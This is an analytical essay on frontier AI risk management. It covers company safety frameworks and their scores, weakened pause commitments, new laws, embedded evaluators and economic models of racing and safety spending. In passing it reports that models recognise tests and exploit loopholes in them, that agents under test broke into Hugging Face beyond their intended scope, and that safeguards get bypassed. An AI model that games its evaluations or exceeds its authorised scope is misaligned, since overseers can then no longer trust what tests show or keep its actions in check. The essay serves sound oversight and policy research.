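Risk management includes deciding which dangers to test a model for and who can stop its release. Without those decisions, a company can employ many safety researchers and still release a dangerous model. Governments have begun to require parts of risk management by law. Risk management and regulation have both advanced since 2020, when the literature on AGI described existing risk standards and the United Nations as unprepared. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and the European Union and three American states have passed laws that cover the most capable models. But the frameworks contain few firm commitments, and outsiders can seldom check whether companies keep them.

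### How a safety framework works

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many developers promised to write their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so and six had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

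A typical framework has four parts:

1. **Danger.** The company names a harm, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a model's help.
2. **Threshold.** It chooses the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely.
3. **Test.** It measures whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. **Safeguards.** If the model has reached it, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

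Suppose the threshold is that the model substantially helps novices. The company could ask 50 novices to plan a laboratory procedure with the model and another 50 to plan it with only a search engine. If 30 people in the first group succeed and 10 in the second, the model has tripled the success rate. The company would then need filters that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model. If it couldn't provide them, a strict framework would require it to withhold the model.

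Stelling and colleagues divide safeguards into three groups. Containment stops people from stealing a model and stops the model from copying itself to outside systems. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, make misuse harder. Assurance means positive evidence that a system is safe when containment and deployment measures may not be enough. A developer can argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that controls would stop it from doing harm, or that it is unlikely to try. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, so developers will have to rely more on the other two, which are harder to test.

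### What the frameworks cover

Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger. The most common are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few frameworks cover harmful manipulation, and only Google DeepMind's included all four.

Most companies don't explain why they left other dangers out. OpenAI and Meta do publish their criteria, which include that a risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excludes self-replicating AI and nuclear weapons because it considers research on their likelihood immature. Immature research is a reasonable argument against setting a precise threshold, but a company that excludes dangers on that basis will tend to ignore them until somebody else has studied them.

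The frameworks mainly address two of the five risks that experts rated most severe in Saeri and colleagues' study: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. They mostly leave out races between developers, concentrated power and false information. They also mostly leave out everyday harms such as discrimination, an omission that some critics consider a serious mistake. Some of these gaps are for governments to fill, because a company can't test a model for a race between companies.

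The frameworks are weakest on dangers that nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues scored every company at 10% or less on its plans to discover new kinds of risk. The attack on Hugging Face shows why such plans matter, because OpenAI's agents did something it had not planned for while it was testing them for hacking ability, a danger already on its list.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed answer and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider pausing" scores lower than "we will pause". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

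| Part of risk management | Highest score | Median | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Internal governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 51% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. If one company scored 80% for its audits and 0% for its whistleblowing policy, and another scored the reverse, each would average 40%, but a company that matched the better score on both would average 80%.

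This makes the low scores for governance hard to excuse. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors. Yet the median score for having such an officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

The low scores for analysis may be due more to gaps in the science, since even the companies' best practices combined reach only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A limit such as "no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people" would let outsiders judge whether a threshold was strict enough. Companies usually use words like "severe" or "acceptable" instead, which nobody can measure a model against.

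SaferAI graded documents, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that writes well. For example, xAI promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not how good it is. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. The scores apply to policies from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy, which came first. Still, this is the easier of the two main assessments to check, because the scoring notes include quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

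### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (latest edition July 2026) compares nine companies on safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, governance and current harms. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (highest possible 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
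|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for controlling AI at or above human level, its monitoring of AI in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. It was the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers called the leading companies' attempts constructive but "entirely inadequate".

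Small changes in grade between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary for a C+. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is far too large to result from such a small difference in score.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, because a company that publishes its weights can't monitor every user. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and they scored more than twice as high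 as Mistral.

Axios also objected that several reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own views. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. An expert who opposed such a prohibition could reasonably give different grades. Another indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and four of the nine did not.

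The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate the results. The institute also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

The index and SaferAI's scores both suggest that the frameworks are weak. Their agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because the index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though different people do the grading.

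### Weaker promises to pause

The most important promise in the early frameworks was to stop if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic's original policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each specifying the protections needed for models of a given ability. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time.

In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if one careful company stopped, it would fall behind while the others carried on. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own.

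Anthropic's argument has some merit, since pausing could increase the danger if a less careful company took the lead. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure their risk against their competitors' risk, standards can fall across the industry. Suppose three companies each promise to be no more dangerous than the other two. If one lowers its standards, the other two can follow without breaking their promises.

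Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support an option to slow or pause development if the leading companies, including those in China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify. Their proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The early frameworks had some effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first. Anthropic also introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and says this proved feasible. Although this is the company's own account, it is evidence that a framework can lead to real protections.

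### Do the safeguards work?

A firm promise helps only if the tests detect the danger and the safeguards stop it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at recognising tests and now exploit loopholes in them more often.

The evidence on safeguards against misuse is also discouraging. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, describes models with advanced biological and chemical abilities whose safeguards people can consistently get around. It now treats society's ability to withstand failures as a separate research area because prevention alone has proved insufficient. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, but people still need a way to check the AI doing the overseeing.

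But the same statement concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Better science would not have helped in those cases if developers had no strong reason to apply what they already knew. This is the best argument for binding rules, even though the science of testing is immature.

### Four sets of rules

Most risk management for advanced AI is still voluntary, but four sets of rules now apply to the most capable models or soon will.

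| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
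| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The details for the three states come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

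Companies can show that they comply with the EU rules by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks.

California's law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law also covers models that companies use only internally, which matters after the Hugging Face attack.

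Lawmakers have mostly focused on the dangers that companies had already put in their frameworks. The laws make those dangers harder to ignore but do much less about concentrated power or the gradual loss of human judgment.

Maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California or New York. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, as is New York's for a first violation. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were about $1 million every 42 minutes. A small fine can still damage a company's reputation, but avoiding one doesn't by itself justify the cost of a long delay.

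California's law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Promising to stop at a measurable threshold therefore carries a legal risk that promising to "consider appropriate measures" largely avoids. The EU's code limits this problem by setting criteria for the framework itself, and the Illinois audits may help by letting outsiders regularly see what companies do.

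China also regulates AI services, and Irigoyen and colleagues describe a 2023 measure there that requires security evaluations of services able to influence public opinion. The Safety Index reviewers thought Chinese developers relied too heavily on such rules, and called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

Governments can also act without a dedicated AI law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June. A government can stop a release quickly with an emergency order, but developers don't learn from it in advance what tests or safeguards would be enough.

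### Evaluators inside the companies

Two recent changes make it easier for outsiders to check what companies do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

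These arrangements address one of the main weaknesses of the Safety Index, which has to trust what companies say. An important difference from bank examination is that an AI company can end the scrutiny by withdrawing its invitation. The evaluators can expose a problem, but the company still decides whether to stop a release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

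An effect that small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training. A delay at one company gives the rest of society very little more time to prepare, but the extra weeks may still be worthwhile if they make Anthropic's model safer.

### Trade-offs in product teams

Frameworks and the new laws mostly concern the companies that build the most capable models. Engineers at the many other companies that turn these models into products also decide how much risk to accept. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents for users. Each developer mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls for each.

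The controls often worked by making the agent less capable. Fifteen developers restricted how freely their agents could adapt, for example by replacing open-ended planning with a fixed sequence of steps. Seven required a person to approve or revise some of the agent's actions. One developer said that the more a team limits an agent's tools, the less valuable the agent becomes.

Twenty-two developers said controls increased engineering costs, 12 described a trade-off with performance, and 10 said safety work competed with business priorities. The developers paid most attention to risks that could hurt the product, such as wrong answers or lost customers, and less to wider effects such as unemployment. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or seemed to lie outside their job, so a risk can go unmanaged even when everyone involved knows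 about it.

Spending more would not have solved every problem. Thirteen developers said mature controls for agents didn't yet exist, and 17 worried that the available ones were inconsistent. Many teams use one AI model to check another, but the checker can make the same sort of mistake as the model it checks.

The figures show how many people raised each point in conversation, so they don't measure how common these problems are across the industry. All the participants worked for one company and already had experience dealing with risks. Teams without that experience may well do less to manage them. The trade-off is easy to understand, since an agent that needs permission for every step saves its user little time.

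### How much of the complaint still holds?

The law now addresses catastrophic risks from AI, and leading developers have formal processes for managing them. But risk management is still weak, and the evidence for this is fairly strong even without the Safety Index's grades. Companies have relaxed their promises to pause, they rarely state how much risk they will accept, and most of those that SaferAI assessed lack independent checks that other industries have used for decades. This criticism applies most to Mistral, which promised a framework but has not published one, and less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have given outside evaluators access.

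It is harder to judge whether regulation is too weak, because most of it is so new. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Laws that require companies to publish plans and report incidents are a sensible response, because they produce evidence without prescribing technical details. But they don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

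Timing is the other reason for concern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. Illinois is the first American state to require such audits, but they don't begin until 2028, two years after AI agents broke into another company during a test. Until then, the public will depend largely on evaluators the companies choose to admit.

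## Why might developers do too little, and how much would be enough?

When Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, it lost time to its competitors. But if the delay makes the model safer, most of the benefit will go to other people, including many who never use Anthropic's products. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect developers to spend too little on safety.

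Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and prevents an average of $100 million in damage, of which only $5 million would have fallen on the company. Taking the precaution leaves the company $5 million worse off, although society as a whole gains $90 million. Managers who weigh only the company's own costs and benefits would therefore skip it, even if they aren't reckless.

Safety research has a second externality, because rivals can use published results without paying for them. A company that keeps its results secret prevents this but leaves other companies' users exposed to a danger it knows how to reduce.

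Many people inside the companies seem to recognise the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a letter is easy, so this doesn't show that the companies would accept a particular limit. But it is what one would expect from people who think their company would lose out by slowing down alone.

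### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how competition could lead careful people to take large risks. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

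A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains seε/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the reduction raises the chance of disaster by ε, so the team loses ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In either case, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

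The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case with μ = 2 and maximum enmity.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each has less to lose by taking risks. With five teams, a team that takes no extra risk will probably lose the race anyway. Halving the enmity between teams would reduce the five-team risk from 60% to 20% when nobody knows anything, and from 67% to about 45% in the other two cases.

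More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team has reason to take more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. Both results have exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

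The percentages only illustrate the direction of each effect, since nobody can measure enmity or μ. The model also has a single race with one winner, in which each developer chooses its level of safety once, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and can learn from smaller failures. The result about information is awkward for regulators, who need to know what each company can do. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement depends on. Disclosure therefore looks safer with a binding rule than without one.

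In a contest model that McLean and colleagues included in their review, Naudé and Dimitri study which teams enter the race. Every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses. A team's chance of winning is ax/(b + x + y), where x is its investment, y is its rival's, a is the best chance its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c, the team's competitive strength is a/c − b. When every team maximises its chance of winning, limited only by the need to avoid an expected loss, only the strongest team invests.

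For example, suppose both teams have b = 2 and c = 0.1, but a is 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other. Their strengths are then 6 and 4. The stronger team invests 6 units. Each unit the weaker team then invested would cost 0.1 and return less than 0.075 on average. If the stronger team cared about profit instead, it would invest only 2 units when unopposed, so the weaker team could enter.

Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of serious competitors would probably stay small. They proposed that governments tax the winner according to how unfriendly its AGI is, and use public procurement to direct research towards safer systems. The tax would discourage investment in dangerous systems if officials could tell how dangerous a system was and could still collect the tax. But teams in their model choose only how much to invest, not how to divide the money between speed and safety, so the model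 is of little use for predicting whether the few remaining teams will be careful.

### The prize and the shared danger

Companies could race both because each wants to beat the others and because each ignores part of the danger it creates for them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure these two incentives separately. In the main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

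On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of that difference in risk, and the ignored danger accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44%. However, Gan set the strength of the contest to make the companies race as fast as the scenario assumes. This attributes to the contest all the speed that the other forces can't explain, so the split is only as accurate as the assumed speed.

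Gan finds that requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies would still be racing. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down by less than it does. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow AI development. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

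Even the common rule in this model maximises only the companies' combined payoff, leaving out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else. If a catastrophe would harm the public far more than the companies, the best pace for society could be even slower.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an even bleaker race, in which the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect each racer's decision. For example, if two countries each believe that AGI will arrive on the same date and be equally dangerous whoever builds it, a country that holds back faces the same danger as if it had raced and also loses the prize, so it may as well race.

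*Against racing to AGI* rejects the premises, arguing that racing itself makes a catastrophe more likely, that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and that countries can cooperate instead. The main question is whether holding back changes the total risk. If a rival would fill the gap at once, restraint achieves little by itself. If restraint also slows the rival, for example because the rival copies the leader's methods, it lowers the total risk, and racing becomes much harder to justify.

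### Forces that favour safety

Developers also have selfish reasons to be careful. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes optimists who point to civil or criminal liability for companies that fail to make their products safe. If courts could make a developer pay for all the damage it caused, the externality would largely disappear. But someone would have to prove what caused the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of its victims' losses. Liability therefore deters moderate accidents better than the largest disasters, after which there might be no working courts.

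Customers reward safety when they can see it. A bank will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its records. This may explain why the IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed focused most on risks that could hurt the product. But a customer has little reason to pay extra for protection against a pathogen that would mostly kill strangers.

Concern for their reputation gives developers a reason to prevent some harms that customers would otherwise ignore, because a notorious accident can drive away employees, investors and buyers. But it can also encourage them to hide failures, so this incentive works best when outsiders can investigate.

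Unlike the other three, regulation can bind every competitor at once. A company that must test its models for three months doesn't fall behind if its rivals must do the same. But the current fines are small compared with the stakes. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and they will have to earn a profit on that investment. Companies do have incentives to make AI safe, but these are strongest for visible product faults and weakest for rare catastrophes that mostly harm other people.

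### When does safety work stop being worthwhile?

Even if developers do less safety work than society would want, how much they should do still depends on what more work would achieve. The thousandth researcher to test a model may find nothing, even if the first found an obvious flaw.

A simple formula shows how this works. Let s be safety's share of a developer's resources and p the chance of a disaster with no safety work. Safety work reduces that chance to p·exp(−ks), where k measures how effective the work is. If a disaster would cost L and moving all the resources to safety would cost C, the total expected cost is:

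L·p·exp(−ks) + C·s

As safety's share rises, the first term falls and the second grows. The total is lowest when one more unit of safety saves as much as it costs, which happens at s = ln(kpL/C)/k. If kpL is smaller than C, even the first unit costs more than it saves, so the best share is zero.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They are based on a p of 0.1, a C of 1, and a disaster in which the developer would lose 2 but society as a whole would lose 20.

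| Effectiveness of safety work (k) | Who chooses | Best share for safety | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developer | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | Society | 30% | 0.5% |
| 50 | Developer | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | Society | 9% | 0.1% |

With k = 10, the developer stops at 7%, where one more percentage point would cost it 0.01 and save it about the same amount. Safety is neglected in this example in the sense that that extra point would save society about 0.1, ten times its cost.

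More effective safety work narrows the gap between the developer's chosen share and society's best share from 23 percentage points to less than 5. With k = 50, society's best share is only 9%, because a small amount of work greatly reduces the danger. But if k fell to 0.5, society's best share would be zero, because safety work would hardly reduce the danger. Someone who believed that would have a reason to slow or stop development instead, an option the formula leaves out.

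No one knows the real values. Experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds, and k is probably harder to estimate than p, because estimating it requires knowing how many disasters a given amount of research would prevent.

### Gan's division of computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the problem in much more detail. One developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. As in the race model, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, here meaning a permanent loss of human control. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range.

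Computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, with diminishing returns. Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, and raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then takes computing power from customers and gives it to safety, while capability research continues at the same pace. The first two columns of the table show each constant division, and the larger safety shares are calculated from Gan's formulas.

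| Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Fall in percentage points for each extra point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 75% | n/a |
| 15% | 35% | 58% | 1.8 |
| 31% | 19% | 41% | 1.1 |
| 46% | 4% | 31% | 0.6 |

Each extra point achieves less than the one before, and customers lose more. The regulator can reduce the chance of catastrophe to 51% instead of 58%, for the same loss to customers as in the second row (about two months' worth of average service), by giving safety more of the computing power early. Safety gets more than a third at the start, and its share falls in steps to 5% by the midpoint of the capability scale. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later stage, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

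These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety research works. Gan took the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict system of risk assessments would reduce the danger from 75% to 40%, assumed a 12-month pause would have the same effect, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model also assumes that lessons from weak systems remain useful for strong ones, that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that a regulator can see and enforce how the company uses its chips. Because of these assumptions, the 51% is a calculation about one scenario rather than a forecast.

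Sometimes it is better to take the computing power from capability research than from customers. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays better models for customers. In Gan's calculations, capability research becomes the better source once it takes up more than 64% of computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes computing for free users, so research's share could be below 64%.

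### Proposals for minimum shares

The best-known target comes from a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. A target set as a share is simple to state and grows with the company's research. Because this one also covers ethical use, it isn't directly comparable with the roughly 6% of research computing that Anthropic reported for safety. With the invented numbers above, a third would be slightly more than society wanted when k was 10, and several times what it wanted when k was 50.

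The AI Futures Project suggests setting minimums for how developers use their computing power once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. In one example, developers would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies could keep earning money from customers while capabilities research slowed, and they would use some of the extra time for safety research. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check that they met both minimums.

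To discourage companies from relabelling capability work as safety, the proposal would require them to publish the code and results of anything they did with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A developer could still use the share for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the findings with its competitors. However, companies might keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the minimum at about 5% and raising it only if the work produces more safety than capability.

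IFP, an American think tank, proposes incentives that would apply only after a company crossed a risk threshold, instead of a permanent share of resources for safety. Officials would identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. The incentives would encourage companies that crossed one to shift resources towards safety research, resilience or new uses for existing AI. This avoids diverting resources to precautions too early, but it relies on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

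### The case against fixed shares

Good safety projects may be scarcer than money or chips. If a company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to safety, and its total computing power doubles every six months, the amount for safety doubles too, but the number of experienced safety researchers won't grow that fast. A company required to devote 25% might fill the quota with huge experiments that teach it little, even though hiring ten more good researchers would help more. The right share also varies by company. One that adapts other developers' models for use in spreadsheets needs less safety research than one training a system that can do AI research.

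Minimum shares can also delay the benefits of AI, including better medicines. The delay may be shorter than expected from the percentages alone, because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips. In Gan's model, halving capability research from 50% to 25% of computing power lengthens the 18-month period by only about four months. By the same formula, cutting it to 5%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, would lengthen the period to about 33 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5% share would, which would bring the period down to about 28 months. Whether 10 to 15 extra months are worth it depends on how much risk they remove and what people lose by waiting.

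The timing of safety work is harder to settle. The AI Futures Project considers constant shares second-best because most of the time they gain comes early, while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's results instead favour giving safety its largest share at the start. They disagree mainly about whether early lessons still apply later and how much AI will speed up safety research. In Gan's model, safety's share would rise over time relative to customers' share only if safety research became more than three times as productive by the end of the period. That seems plausible, given that AI already does much of the research at leading companies.

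Gan's work offers some support for simple rules. A regulator could set a constant split between safety and capability work without knowing how productive safety research would be, and still come within about 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule, as long as safety work didn't also advance capability. If it did, the error could reach nearly six points. Finding out how much safety research speeds up capability may therefore be more urgent than choosing between, say, 20% and 25%.

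For now, a modest minimum with published results seems more defensible than a permanent requirement of one third. The results would show how much useful work companies can do with the extra resources, information that is missing from every calculation here.

### What AI researchers want

Most AI researchers favour more safety research. In surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, the share who wanted society to prioritise it more or much more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Respondents to the 2023 survey again broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. In July 2025, Grace said that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon, replying to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The 2023 survey took place well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and before much of the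 recent growth in safety papers, so opinion may have shifted either way since.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but declined because many of the questions seemed to come from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a disaster. His objection matters most for the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the remaining respondents would be a more worried group, which could also affect the answers about priorities.

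The surveys also measure only whether researchers want more or less work on safety, not how much. A researcher who wants safety's share of budgets to rise from 3% to 4% would give the same answer, "more", as one who wants it to rise to a third. To learn how much researchers consider enough, a survey would have to offer specific shares and state the trade-offs of each, such as months of delay to new medicines.

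## Is attention going to the wrong risks?

People who think AI is dangerous can still object to putting more effort into the dangers of AGI. Some say this work draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, or from slower damage to people who use chatbots every day. Others think AGI researchers exaggerate the danger, or describe it in a way that leads to bad policy. These critics mainly disagree with AGI researchers about which harms should come first, and few of them want less work on AI's harms overall.

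### Discrimination and other present harms

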